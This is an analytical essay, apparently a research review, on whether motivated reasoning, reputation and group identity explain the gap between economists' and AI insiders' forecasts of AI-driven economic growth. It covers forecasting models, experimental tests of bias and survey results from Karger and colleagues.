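*r* = (*m* + *kc*) / (1 + *k*)

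When *k* is 1, a forecaster who privately expects 6% will report 4% among peers who say 2% and 13% among peers who say 20%, a gap of nine percentage points. The table below shows how the gap depends on *k*. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates of how much any real forecaster cares about status.

| Weight on standing (*k*) | Report if peers say 2% | Report if peers say 20% | Gap in percentage points |
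|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 6% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 5.2% | 8.8% | 3.6 |
| 1 | 4% | 13% | 9 |
| 3 | 3% | 16.5% | 13.5 |

We can't infer a forecaster's motive from the forecast they report. If an economist's peers say 2% and the economist says 4%, the private estimate could be 4% with no concern for status, 6% with *k* at 1, or 10% with *k* at 3. The formula also describes someone who isn't shading at all. A forecaster whose own research leads to an estimate of 6%, and who considers the peers' 2% equally reliable, would average the two and sincerely believe 4%. That forecaster would also say 4% in private, while one who was shading from 6% would say 6%.

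The effect of shading also depends on where *c* comes from. Suppose *c* is the average of what a group's members report, and they all have the same *k*. Shading then draws the high and low forecasts together, but the average report still equals the average private estimate. This kind of conformity could explain why economists agree with one another, but not why they disagree with insiders. Conformity can create a gap only if something else holds *c* in place. That could be a number economists inherited, such as the 2% trend, or the forecasts of a few prominent people. Members could also be mistaken about what their colleagues privately think, as they would have to be in the example, where everybody in both camps privately expects 6%.

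### Why a reputation for accuracy can distort a forecast

Forecasters who want to look accurate may not report exactly what they believe. Economists have studied why, usually in investment managers and business forecasters. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who worry about their reputations may rationally copy one another and ignore useful private information.

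Their model has two managers who invest one after the other. Each is either smart or dumb but doesn't know which. Employers judge them by their decisions and by how the investment turns out. Smart managers each see "a piece of the same truth" (Moreno de Barreda, *Reputational Herding*, lecture slides), while dumb ones see unrelated noise. Agreement therefore suggests both managers are smart, and if they are both wrong, they share the blame.

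Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed in a comment on that paper that copying can occur even if smart people don't tend to see the same things. Suppose everyone starts with a 60% chance that growth will stay normal, and each forecaster's private evidence is right 70% of the time. Anna's evidence points to normal growth and she says so, which raises the chance to 78%. Ben's evidence points to a boom, which brings his estimate back down to 60%. Ben still forecasts normal growth, because it is both his honest best guess and the better bet if he wants to look well informed. Listeners hear two forecasts of normal growth and may treat the agreement as confirmation, although the private evidence was evenly split. A group of AI insiders who all started out leaning towards a boom could mislead itself in the same way.

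Even a forecaster with nobody to copy has a reason to report a number closer to the shared view than their honest estimate. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, consider forecasters who share a starting view with their audience and also have private evidence. Suppose the shared view is 2% growth, the private evidence points to 10%, and both are equally reliable, so the honest estimate is 6%. An audience that expects honesty can infer from a report of 6% that the evidence pointed to 10%, and will later compare that 10% with actual growth. The forecaster expects growth of about 6%, so the evidence will probably look four points too high. If the forecaster reports 4% instead, the audience will infer that the evidence pointed to 6%, the growth the forecaster expects.

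This is the same 4% that the reporting model gives when the shared starting view replaces the peers' forecast and *k* is 1. Here *k* is the reliability of the shared view divided by the reliability of the private evidence, rather than an arbitrary taste for approval. The weaker a forecaster's own evidence, the stronger the temptation to shade the forecast toward the shared view.

A sensible audience would eventually notice that forecasters are shading their forecasts and allow for it. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that forecasts then become vague rather than systematically cautious. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011) write in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* that forecasters in this situation can credibly convey whether their evidence points above or below the shared view, but not by how much. An economist might convince colleagues that AI will speed up growth, but not that it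 will add five percentage points rather than one.

Competition pushes forecasts away from the consensus. Suppose everyone who turns out to be right shares a prize. If 50 people forecast 2% and have an even chance of being right, each can expect 1% of the prize. If one other person forecasts 20%, with only a 5% chance of being right, that person can expect 5% of it. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that forecasters in such a contest will put too much weight on their private evidence. The prize can be a reputation, either as the person who foresaw explosive growth or as the economist who didn't predict a boom when everyone around them did.

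Marinovic and colleagues estimated whether the incentive to stand out or the incentive to conform was stronger among the professional forecasters whose predictions of US growth appeared in Business Week between 1972 and 2004. The forecasters gave their private evidence a weight of 0.27, when honest forecasters with the same information would have given it 0.13. A forecaster whose honest estimate was one point above the shared view therefore reported about two points above it, equivalent to a *k* of roughly −0.5. This exaggeration counts against the idea that growth forecasters always move their predictions towards the consensus.

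That result doesn't prove that they were competing for attention. The estimate assumes that everyone had the same prior, and Marinovic and colleagues acknowledge that different priors could make exaggeration look larger than it was. Overconfidence could also explain the result. Mitchell and Pearce's *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* has evidence that bears more directly on motive. Its results from the Wall Street Journal's panel are consistent with independent forecasters making more radical predictions than those employed by financial institutions. Independent forecasters may have more to gain from being noticed, but they may also have held unusual views to begin with.

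Business Week's readers could compare a forecast with the outcome twelve months later, but nobody will be able to check forecasts of transformative AI for years. Marinovic and colleagues note that if the outcome never became known, forecasters who cared only about reputation would repeat the shared view, because departing from it could only reveal noise in their evidence. They also cite research on financial analysts that found more herding at longer horizons. A forecast for 2035 may therefore be more vulnerable to peer pressure than a forecast for next year. In a camp whose shared view is 20% growth, that pressure would keep forecasts high.

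### Motives on both sides

Economists have several possible reasons to prefer a low growth forecast. A forecast of 20% sounds extravagant to most of their colleagues, and it would be embarrassing if it proved wrong. If people who extrapolate from computing power turn out to be better at forecasting growth, economists will lose some of their authority on the subject. Those who have spent decades on models of gradual automation would also like those models to stay useful. Career incentives probably matter too, but less directly. Leading journals favor papers that measure effects, and nobody can measure the effect of a technology that doesn't exist yet. This gives young economists a reason to avoid the topic, but not a reason to forecast 2% growth if they do address it.

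Insiders have motives to forecast rapid progress. Many own shares that would be worth far more if AI transformed the economy. A company that expects to change the world finds it easier to recruit people and raise money. People without shares, including safety researchers who gave up other careers because they thought AI would matter more than anything else, may still want their work to be important. Insiders who talked about rapid progress before it was fashionable would also like credit for seeing it early.

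Owning shares in their company probably influences what most employees believe more than it leads them to exaggerate deliberately. An ordinary employee's forecast barely affects the company's value, so they would gain almost no money by exaggerating it. But believing that their shares will be worth a fortune is pleasant, and Kunda's account of motivated reasoning explains how someone could reach that belief while feeling objective. A chief executive can profit from a public forecast because investors may act on it.

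Financial analysts' interests can affect their forecasts. Marinovic and colleagues cite evidence that optimistic analysts have had more successful careers than equally accurate peers, and that analysts' optimism may help their employers win investment-banking business. They also cite studies in which competition between analysts reduced this bias and personal reputation limited conflicts of interest. Reputation can thus make forecasters more honest in some settings, even though it can make them too cautious in others.

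People on both sides have publicly made such accusations, including Klement on Investing against AI experts and Besiroglu against economists. Each accusation is plausible, but each focuses on motives that would push forecasts in the direction the accuser already thinks is wrong.

Both camps also have motives that could push their forecasts in the opposite direction. A developer may want to play down AI's risks to avoid regulation, and avoid forecasts of explosive growth because they imply that many customers and voters will lose their jobs. An economist who forecasts a boom can stand out in a crowded profession, attract journalists and perhaps get a job at an AI company. These motives could partly cancel out the more familiar ones, and nobody has measured which are stronger.

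The main objection to explaining forecasts by motives is that so many motives are available. If a developer warns that AI is dangerous, critics can say it is advertising how powerful its product is, and if it calls AI safe, they can say it is protecting its sales. Because commercial interest would explain either statement equally well, it doesn't explain why the developer made the one it did. Critics could tell nearly the same stories about experts on climate change or nuclear war.

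A charge of bias is informative if it makes a prediction that could turn out to be false. If owning shares raises forecasts, employees who own more should forecast higher growth than colleagues who do the same work and own less. If fear of ridicule lowers economists' forecasts, they should give higher numbers when nobody can identify them. But even an anonymous survey may not reveal private beliefs. Marinovic and colleagues report that professional forecasters often seem to answer anonymous surveys with the same numbers they have already prepared for publication.

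Psychologists faced the same difficulty in the 1970s. Kunda recounts that critics said they could explain every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning without mentioning motives. People who drew flattering conclusions about themselves might have found those conclusions more plausible because of what they already believed. An economist who expects 2% growth and an AI insider who expects 20% could both give this explanation for their forecasts.

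## How can motivated reasoning be told apart from different starting beliefs?

Suppose two forecasters, Asha and Boris, hear an AI company predict explosive growth. Asha starts out giving such growth a 50% chance. She thinks the company would predict it 80% of the time if it were coming and 20% of the time if it weren't, so by Bayes' rule she moves to 80%. Boris starts at 10%. He thinks the company would predict explosive growth 95% of the time either way, because it has investors to please, so he stays at 10%. Both have responded correctly to the evidence as they see it, though an observer might call Asha gullible or Boris stubborn.

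Clara also starts at 10%, but she trusts the company as much as Asha does, so the prediction should raise her estimate to 31%. She would hate to tell her colleagues that she had changed her mind, though, so she finds a reason to dismiss the prediction and stays at 10%. Only Clara's reasoning is motivated, but she and Boris give the same answers before and after hearing the prediction.

Asking Clara and Boris to explain themselves wouldn't help much. Clara can give the same reason that Boris honestly holds, that the company would have predicted a boom anyway, and she may well believe it by the time she says it.

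The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath raised this problem in 2019 for research on climate change. People who reject a message about the climate may dislike its conclusion, or they may want the right answer and distrust the source. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, give a similar reason why the standard experiments often can't establish causation. Researchers typically show people evidence that is favourable or unfavourable to their political party. But supporters of different parties also start with different beliefs about the issue, and randomly assigning the evidence doesn't randomise those beliefs.

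Researchers can partly address this by asking people about a source before they hear its message. If Clara has already written down 80% and 20%, researchers can calculate that she should end at 31% and see that she fell 21 points short. But people often move less than Bayes' rule requires even when they have no stake in the answer, so her shortfall might only be ordinary caution. Researchers have therefore tested whether people move further on good news than on bad. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) lists three studies that found this pattern and five that did not.

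A motive may also have shaped a forecaster's starting beliefs long ago. If Boris came to distrust AI companies because his friends did, that distrust is now one of his starting beliefs, and testing how he handles new evidence won't reveal where it came from.

### Assigning a side at random

Researchers can randomly assign people to sides in a dispute, though not to careers in economics or AI. In 1995 Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer gave pairs of people opposite sides of a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. Both members of a pair read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knew the other had read them. They also knew that a judge had read the same material and decided how much, if anything, to award. Before negotiating, they said what they considered a fair settlement.

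Some participants learned whether they were the plaintiff or the defendant before reading the testimony, and others only afterwards. Everyone knew their role before negotiating, but only the first group could read the testimony with that role in mind. Because roles were assigned at random, plaintiffs and defendants should have started with the same beliefs on average.

Pairs who knew their roles in advance settled less often. Babcock and her colleagues concluded that people who know their role interpret the evidence in their own favour, which makes a reasonable offer look unfair. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and found the same pattern, but with a substantially smaller effect.

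This design deals with starting beliefs better than any other in this section. However, people who know they will soon negotiate have a sensible reason to look for facts that help their side, and having those facts could make them hold out longer even if their beliefs don't change. The judgements of fairness are therefore more informative about motivated reasoning than the settlement rate.

A version for AI could give volunteers the same file of evidence about AI and productivity. Half would pitch an AI company to investors, and the other half would argue against investing. Some would learn their task before reading the file and some after. All would then forecast growth, with a prize for matching a neutral panel's verdict. If the two sides' forecasts differed more among those who knew their task in advance, having a side would have affected how they read the evidence. But an hour-long role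 is a poor substitute for a career, and the result couldn't show whether such a process produced Amodei's forecast or Acemoglu's.

Real careers occasionally follow nearly the same sequence. Charles Jones, for instance, wrote his article on AI and growth before Anthropic approached him. One could compare his later forecasts with the article, but the evidence has changed in the meantime, and we can't observe what he would have forecast if he had stayed at Stanford.

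### Misreading unwelcome numbers

Dan Kahan suspected that people who are good with numbers use that skill to defend what they already believe. He calls this "motivated numeracy". Consider some invented results for 250 companies:

| | Productivity rose | Productivity did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted AI | 150 | 50 |
| Did not adopt AI | 40 | 10 |

Productivity rose at 75% of the companies that adopted AI and 80% of those that didn't. A hasty reader sees the 150 successes among the adopters and concludes that AI helped. If the experimenter swaps the two row labels, the adopters have the higher success rate.

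Kahan, Ellen Peters, Erica Dawson and Paul Slovic gave just over 1,100 Americans a table of this kind, with figures about either a skin cream or a ban on carrying concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers usually got the skin-cream version right. With the handgun version, they did much better when the right answer suited their politics, so the gap between liberals and conservatives was widest among the most numerate.

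Later studies have given less support to the idea that skill makes the problem worse. *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019) tested 746 people in Western Europe with figures about immigration. It reproduced the basic effect but found no evidence that highly numerate people were more polarised. Ballarini and Sloman reported failing to replicate Kahan's result. A 2017 post on Kahan's blog at the Cultural Cognition Project questioned whether their study, which set out to test a way of reducing bias, was a convincing replication.

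*Sorting fact from fiction* (2026), a study of how people judge news on politicised subjects, found that cognitive ability generally helped people accept correct information that contradicted their own position, but amplified motivated judgements on some topics. Complex topics produced more motivated reasoning than simple ones. If that holds outside news stories, motivated reasoning is likely on a question as complicated as AI's effect on growth.

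Starting beliefs can still explain some of these results. Someone with good reasons to think AI raises productivity might glance at 150 successes, see what they expected and stop there. If the figures seemed to show that AI had failed, the same person would check them again, as a scientist would check an instrument that gave a strange reading. This person will make more mistakes when a hasty reading gives the answer they expect, even if they don't want either answer to be true.

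### A message that should teach nothing

Thaler avoids this problem by fitting each message to what the participant already believes. Participants answer a factual question, such as what the US murder rate was at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. They give the median of their beliefs, which is the number they think the true answer is equally likely to be above or below.

Each participant then sees a message, from one of two sources picked at random, that the true answer is above or below that number. "True News" always sends a correct message and "Fake News" always sends a false one. Participants aren't told which source sent the message and must estimate the chance that it was True News.

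Participants have just said that "above" and "below" are equally likely to be right, so they should learn nothing about the source from either message. An unmotivated person will rate both messages the same, regardless of the number they started with. If Republicans trust the source more when it reports a higher murder rate under Obama, and Democrats trust it more when it reports a lower one, their starting beliefs about the murder rate can't explain the difference.

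In Thaler's model, a motivated person treats the attractiveness of a message as though it were extra evidence:

log-odds that the source is True News = log-odds before the message + *φm*

Here *m* is how much more the person would like the message to be true than false, and *φ* is how susceptible the person is to such wishes. For an unmotivated person, *φ* is zero. Suppose someone starts at 50%, and *φm* is 0.18 for a welcome message and −0.18 for an unwelcome one. They would rate the welcome message about 54.5% likely to be true and the unwelcome one about 45.5%.

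Thaler found roughly that nine-point gap in a 2018 experiment with people in the United States, recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Of these, 987 passed his attention checks and 897 preferred one of the two main parties. On political topics, they thought a message favouring their party was 9.1 percentage points more likely to come from True News than one that went against it. The gap was clear on eight of the nine political topics, and his estimates imply that it ranged from about four points for people who barely preferred one party to about 14 for the strongest partisans. A preregistered replication a year later, with new participants, confirmed the main results.

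Thaler also asked neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States. Participants trusted messages on these topics less than welcome political messages and more than unwelcome ones, so they seem to have trusted the welcome messages too much and the unwelcome ones too little.

His participants also trusted Fake News about six points more than True News on political topics. This makes sense if motivated reasoning had already pulled their guesses in the direction they preferred. Someone whose guess is too high for that reason will welcome a message saying that the true answer is even higher, which is false. The test gives a hint about how people reached their starting beliefs, but only on questions with a known answer.

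Thaler checked whether participants had misunderstood the task, which could produce similar results. Some might have given their average expectation instead of their median, but the results held among people whose stated ranges were symmetrical. Others might have wanted to cheer for their party without believing the message. They would already have done so in their first guess, so a message that taught them nothing would give them no reason to move further in the same direction. Yet when Thaler let half of the participants guess again, they revised their answers towards their party's side more often than away from it.

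It is harder to exclude the alternative explanation that people may give a hasty first guess that leans against their party, then correct it when the next screen makes them think again. Thaler found no sign that people thought longer about welcome messages. They spent 14.6 seconds on the page when the message was welcome and 14.8 seconds when it was unwelcome.

The test can't separate *φ*, how prone a group is to wishful thinking, from *m*, how much it cares about the answer. If AI insiders had a gap of 12 points and economists a gap of 6, the insiders might be more prone to wishful thinking, or they might be equally prone and care twice as much about the answer.

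### Running the test on economic growth

Thaler's messages require a question whose answer is already known, and nobody yet knows whether growth in 2035 will be above or below 3%. Researchers would therefore have to ask about something in the present or past that matters to the dispute, such as how much output per hour grew last year in US industries that use AI heavily. An insider might give a median estimate of 3% and an economist 1.5%.

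The message has to refer to each person's own number. The table below shows the probability that an unmotivated insider and an unmotivated economist would each give to the source being True News. It assumes that both sources are equally likely, that the insider sees a 90% chance that growth exceeded 2%, and that the economist sees a 20% chance.

| Message | Insider's rating | Economist's rating |
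|---|---|---|
| "Growth was above 2%" | 90% | 20% |
| "Growth was above your own number" | 50% | 50% |
| "Growth was below your own number" | 50% | 50% |

Starting beliefs alone make the two forecasters differ by 70 points when the figure is fixed at 2%. That difference disappears when each forecaster's own number is used instead. If the insider then rated "above" at 55% and "below" at 45%, while the economist did the reverse, that would be evidence that each preferred one answer.

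Forecasts of AI-driven growth are also unusually lopsided, which makes it easy to confuse the median with the average. A forecaster who sees an 80% chance of 2% growth and a 20% chance of 20% growth has a median of 2% and an average of 5.6%. If they give 5.6% as their median, they will sincerely think growth is 80% likely to fall below it, and a researcher could mistake that belief for a wish for slow growth. Thaler asked for a range as well as a median, and a study of AI forecasters would need to do the same.

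The test can also mislead if forecasters shade their first answers. An economist who privately expects 6% growth but reports 4% to please colleagues will find "above 4%" easier to believe than "below 4%". That would look like a wish for fast growth, and it could cancel out a real wish for slow growth in the results. An insider who exaggerates to please other insiders would instead find "below" easier to believe. The test therefore needs to keep answers private and offer some reward for an honest first answer.

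Productivity in one past year may be too dull a topic to arouse much feeling, and specialists may already know the figure. Researchers could instead ask what an unpublished survey of experts predicts for growth in 2035, since that answer already exists but participants couldn't look it up. But an insider might then trust the message "above" because they want other experts to agree with them, not because they want growth to be fast. The result would then reflect a desire for vindication, which is closer to social identity than to financial interest.

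The samples might be small. Thaler measured his gap with a standard error of 0.6 points from 7,902 ratings. The survey by Karger and colleagues included 69 economists. If that many economists each rated nine messages, and their answers were about as noisy as those of Thaler's participants, the standard error would be about 2.1 points. For the survey's 27 people from the AI industry, it would be about 3.4 points. A nine-point gap would be detectable in both groups, but a three-point gap could easily be missed.

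### Changing the name on a statement

Economists can lose friends over unwelcome findings, as David Card did after publishing evidence that raising the minimum wage has little effect on employment. He said in a 2006 interview that some colleagues had treated the work as a betrayal of economics. Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said?*, cite this case along with research by Zubin Jelveh and colleagues, who found that economists' political leanings correlate with the size of the elasticities they report. Growth forecasts also depend heavily on an elasticity. But a correlation can't show whether politics influenced the estimates or the evidence behind the estimates influenced the politics.

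Javdani and Chang therefore ran an experiment on economists. Between October 2017 and April 2018, 2,425 economists in 19 countries rated their agreement with 15 statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Everyone saw the same statements, but Javdani and Chang randomly attributed each one to a mainstream economist, a less mainstream figure or nobody. For one statement, the two names were Friedrich Hayek and Sigmund Freud.

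Average agreement was 3.6 when the name was mainstream. It was 0.26 points, or 7.3%, lower when the name was less mainstream, which is equivalent to about one economist in four moving one step down the scale. It was 0.41 points lower when there was no name. Yet 82% of the participants said afterwards that people should reject an argument only because of its substance.

However, a name can be evidence, since readers who are unsure about a vague statement may reasonably give it more credit if it comes from somebody who has usually been right. Javdani and Chang answer that a real difference in credibility should affect readers of all political views equally. In their data, switching to a less mainstream, usually more left-wing, name lowered agreement by 0.05 standard deviations among economists on the far left and by 0.36 among those on the far right.

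This is evidence against the idea that all economists apply the same discount, but not against honest disagreement about whom to trust. A right-wing economist may have read left-wing authors for years and concluded that they are often wrong. Javdani and Chang would call that biased, because they define unbiased updating as processing information independently of one's existing beliefs. By that definition, Boris is also biased, even though he followed Bayes' rule exactly.

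Another of their checks is more persuasive. Readers who use the name as a clue should need it less on subjects they know well, but Javdani and Chang (2019) reported in the working-paper version that changing or removing the name had similar effects on experts and non-experts. Still, expertise may not help much with statements like these, most of which they describe as complex and open to interpretation.

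Who took part could also have affected the results. Javdani and Chang put the response rate at very roughly 15%, and they excluded another 863 people who started the survey but didn't finish it. The economists who saw no names also read a note saying the researchers had left names out so that participants would judge the content alone. That note may have made them more critical, which would exaggerate the effect of removing a name.

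The method also required Javdani and Chang to deceive participants about who had written the statements, a practice many experimental economists oppose. A study of growth forecasts could avoid lying to participants, because Korinek works at both a university and the Anthropic Institute. Researchers could show everyone his forecast, mentioning only the university to some participants and only the Institute to others.

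If economists agreed less with a high forecast when they saw the name Anthropic, they might just be allowing for a conflict of interest. Researchers could test this explanation by also showing them a low forecast. A company that profits from enthusiasm about AI has little reason to predict slow growth, so readers who worry only about its interests should find a low forecast more credible from Anthropic than from a university. Readers who find it less credible must have some other objection. They might dislike AI companies or doubt that people who work there understand the economy.

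### Weaker measures

A researcher who wants to know whether social identity matters could begin by measuring it. Identification scales ask people how far they agree with statements such as "Being an economist is an important part of who I am." Most research uses a cruder proxy. Kahan, writing for the Cultural Cognition Project, doubts that many people define themselves by their politics, but he considers political outlook a decent proxy for the groups that do matter to them. Most comparisons of AI forecasts use profession in the same way, so they don't distinguish a committed member of the economics profession from someone who happens to have an economics degree.

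If identity pulls forecasts towards the group's view, economists who identify strongly with the profession should make lower forecasts than equally knowledgeable economists who don't. This difference wouldn't prove that identity was the cause, since people who agree with their colleagues probably feel more at home among them. Economists who identify strongly with the profession may also have spent longer in it and learned more from it. Reminding a random half of the participants of their profession before they forecast would help, but a short reminder might have little effect on people who think about economics all day.

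Paying for accuracy could discourage people from shading their forecasts. But an economist who believes 4% will still say 4%, whether the belief came from motivated reasoning or careful study. Thaler's participants showed the bias even though they could win a $10 bonus for accurate answers. He also notes that people in some experiments have given up money to make a political statement, so a small payment may not get people to say what they really think.

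Paying forecasters for accuracy is also difficult when the outcome is a decade away. The bet between MacAskill's side and Moll's puts large sums behind opposing views, which is a reason to think both sides are sincere, but it doesn't explain why they hold those views.

Researchers can also ask forecasters to state the other side's case. For example, an economist would write the best argument for explosive growth, and AI insiders would judge whether they would endorse it. This is a good way to find out whether people disagree because they misunderstand one another, but it isn't a good test of motive, because a skilled lawyer can present the opposing case perfectly and stay just as committed to the client. Failure doesn't reveal motive either, since an economist may have avoided the best arguments because they were unwelcome or may never have come across them.

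No published study appears to have used any of the four experiments to look for motives behind forecasts of transformative AI, or to have measured how strongly these forecasters identify with their group. Javdani and Chang come closest because they studied economists, but the statements in their study covered general economic questions.

| Measure | What it isolates | What it leaves open | Use on AI forecasters |
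|---|---|---|---|
| Random role before or after reading | Effect of having a side while reading evidence | Whether real careers have the same effect | No known use |
| Motivated numeracy | Errors that depend on whether the answer is welcome | Whether people check surprising results more carefully | No known use |
| Thaler's test | Trust in welcome messages over unwelcome ones, with starting beliefs held neutral | Strength of the wish as against susceptibility to it | No known use |
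| Changing the named author | Effect of the source on agreement | Whether readers have honest reasons to distrust the source | On economists, but not about AI |
| Identification scale | Strength of attachment to a group | Whether attachment causes the forecast | No known use |
| Pay for accuracy | Difference between stated and private forecasts | Why people hold the private forecast | Bets, but no known comparison of paid and unpaid forecasts |
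| Stating the other side's case | Understanding of the opposing argument | Why people who understand it still reject it | Forecasters have summarised opponents' arguments, but not as a test of motive |

Thaler's test and an identification scale would be more useful together. If economists who identified strongly with their profession trusted "below" much more than "above", while those who identified less strongly trusted the two equally, differences in training would be a poor explanation for the gap. Thaler found the equivalent pattern in politics, where strong partisans had the largest gaps. Detecting this pattern among 69 economists would be difficult, because splitting them into two groups would raise the standard error for each to about three points.

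## Does a forecaster's profession predict the forecast?

If group loyalty strongly influenced forecasts, economists and AI engineers should give clearly different answers to the same questions. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median economist and the median AI expert agreed about growth up to 2030, but they disagreed when they had to assume that AI would become very capable.

### One questionnaire for everyone

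The survey ran between October 2025 and February 2026. Its 52 AI experts were policy researchers, most of them at think tanks, and research and engineering staff from AI companies. The questionnaire took eight hours on average. Experts earned $100 an hour and could win $500 for the best written explanations, but not for the most accurate forecasts.

Everyone read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

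- **Slow progress:** AI is a useful assistant. It can write a literature review as well as a good PhD student and do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can finish years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

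A capability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do. The descriptions covered what AI could do but not how widely companies would use it, so respondents still had to judge how quickly the economy would adopt it.

Respondents estimated the probability of each scenario and the growth they expected under it. They also gave an overall forecast that accounted for all their uncertainty.

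Economists and AI experts hardly disagreed about the pace of AI progress. On average, economists gave rapid progress a 14.0% chance and AI experts gave it 16.1%. For slow progress, the figures were 38.6% and 38.1%. The general public thought rapid progress most likely, at 18.1%, and superforecasters thought it least likely, at 12.6%.

### Small gaps between groups, wide gaps within them

The table below shows each group's median growth forecasts. The ranges in brackets contain the middle half of the group's forecasts. "2030" means average annual growth over 2025–2029, and "2050" means the same for 2045–2049.

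| Annual US growth | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030, overall forecast | 2.5% (2.0–3.0) | 2.5% (2.1–3.2) | 2.5% (2.3–2.9) |
| 2030, rapid progress | 3.3% (2.9–4.5) | 3.7% (3.0–6.0) | 3.7% (3.0–5.0) |
| 2050, overall forecast | 2.5% (2.0–3.0) | 3.0% (2.1–5.5) | 2.5% (2.2–3.1) |
| 2050, rapid progress | 3.5% (3.0–4.5) | 5.3% (3.1–10.0) | 4.0% (2.6–5.0) |

The public's median growth forecast was 2.4% for 2030, and 4.5% for 2050 if AI progress is rapid. No group's median was close to explosive growth, even assuming that AI outperforms people at most tasks.

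The newsletter article *AI's phony war?* concludes that the divide mostly disappears once both sides have to forecast, "except where it matters most". This fairly describes the overall forecasts.

The largest difference between economists and AI experts is 1.8 percentage points, for 2050 under rapid progress. The AI experts disagreed far more among themselves. A quarter of them forecast 3.1% or less, which is below the economists' median forecast, and another quarter forecast 10% or more. Knowing only that a respondent worked on AI is therefore very little help in predicting their forecast.

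By a rough measure based on standard deviations, profession explains little of the variation in growth forecasts. Karger and colleagues combined the forecasts in each group, including each person's own uncertainty, into a single distribution. For overall growth in 2050, the standard deviation is 2.17 points for economists, 2.29 for AI experts and 2.24 for both together. These figures imply that the difference between the professions accounts for about 2% of the total variance and less than a tenth of the disagreement between individual experts. For 2030, it accounts for almost none.

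Most respondents were also unsure of their own forecasts. Under rapid progress, the typical economist saw a 10% chance that growth in 2050 would be below 1.0% and a 10% chance that it would exceed 7.0%. The AI experts' median of 5.3% falls within that range, and the economists' median falls within the typical AI expert's range of 2.3% to 9.3%.

### Splitting up the disagreement

Karger and colleagues use two imaginary forecasters to show how disagreement about how fast AI will progress differs from disagreement about its effects. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't.

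A's overall forecast is therefore 4.4% and B's is about 2.8%. If B accepted A's 40% and changed nothing else, B's forecast would rise to 3.8%. That would close about two-thirds of the gap, so A and B disagree mainly about AI.

To find out whether real forecasters are like A and B, the researchers split the variance of the forecasts into four parts. They first fitted a bell curve to each person's growth forecasts, using the median and the two ends of the range. They had asked for ranges only for the overall forecast and for rapid progress, so they merged the slow and moderate scenarios and worked out the merged scenario's distribution from the other two.

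We can draw a growth rate at random in three steps. First, we pick a scenario using the group's average probabilities. Then we pick a forecaster, with a better chance of picking someone who thinks that scenario likely. Finally, we pick a growth rate from that person's bell curve. Repeating this many times produces a spread of growth rates, and the variance measures how wide it is.

Some of that variance is between scenarios, because average growth is higher under rapid progress. The rest is within scenarios, because growth is still uncertain when the scenario is fixed. Each portion then splits again, into the uncertainty within a single forecaster's mind and the disagreement between forecasters. The four parts add up to the total:

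total variance = (within scenarios, within forecasters) + (within scenarios, between forecasters) + (between scenarios, within forecasters) + (between scenarios, between forecasters)

| Part of the variance in growth forecasts | What it reflects | Economists, 2030 | Economists, 2050 | AI experts, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within scenarios, within forecasters | A person's doubt about growth, given the pace of AI | 78.7% | 75.3% | 65.1% |
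| Within scenarios, between forecasters | Disagreement about growth, given the pace of AI | 16.1% | 19.4% | 31.1% |
| Between scenarios, within forecasters | A person's doubt about the pace of AI | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Between scenarios, between forecasters | Disagreement about the pace of AI | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

Only the second and fourth rows measure disagreement. For economists' forecasts of growth in 2030, disagreement about the economy accounts for 16.1% of the variance and disagreement about AI for 0.3%. The researchers found the same pattern for superforecasters and the public, and for other outcomes such as unemployment and wealth inequality.

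Economists did disagree about how fast AI would progress. A quarter of them gave slow progress a chance of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. This disagreement barely affected their growth forecasts, because on average they expected even rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth by 2030. An economist who gives rapid progress a 40% chance will therefore forecast only 0.3 points more growth than one who gives it 10%, if they agree about everything else.

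The ratio of 50 to 1 depends on that small effect. Among people who think rapid progress would produce 20% growth, the same difference in probability would move the overall forecast by about five points. So the result describes people who mostly expect capable AI to have little effect on economic growth. It might not hold for the insiders with the boldest forecasts.

### Is the dispute about AI or about economics?

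Cunningham had drawn the opposite conclusion from the published forecasts. "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics," he wrote. In his view, the two camps differ more over how fast AI will improve than over its current economic impact, how quickly companies will adopt it, or how easily its services can replace those of people.

The assumptions behind the published numbers support him. Goldman Sachs counted only tasks up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty, and left out outdoor and physical work. Korinek and Suh's 18% growth figure assumes full automation, but in another of their scenarios some tasks always remain too hard for AI, and the same model produces business-as-usual growth. Ranking the forecasts by how capable they assume AI will be would give roughly the same order as ranking them by growth.

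But the estimates in Cunningham's collection are not independent. The IMF's estimate for Europe uses Acemoglu's framework and nearly all of his inputs, including the assumption that companies can profitably automate 23% of the exposed tasks. The Penn Wharton Budget Model uses the same 23% figure. Economists at the European Central Bank also adapted Acemoglu's framework, and Aghion and Bunel reworked it with their own inputs. Some of the agreement among economists therefore comes from sharing a method. The published figures don't show whether economists borrowed it because they thought it was the best available, which is informational influence, or because referees would accept it, which could be normative influence.

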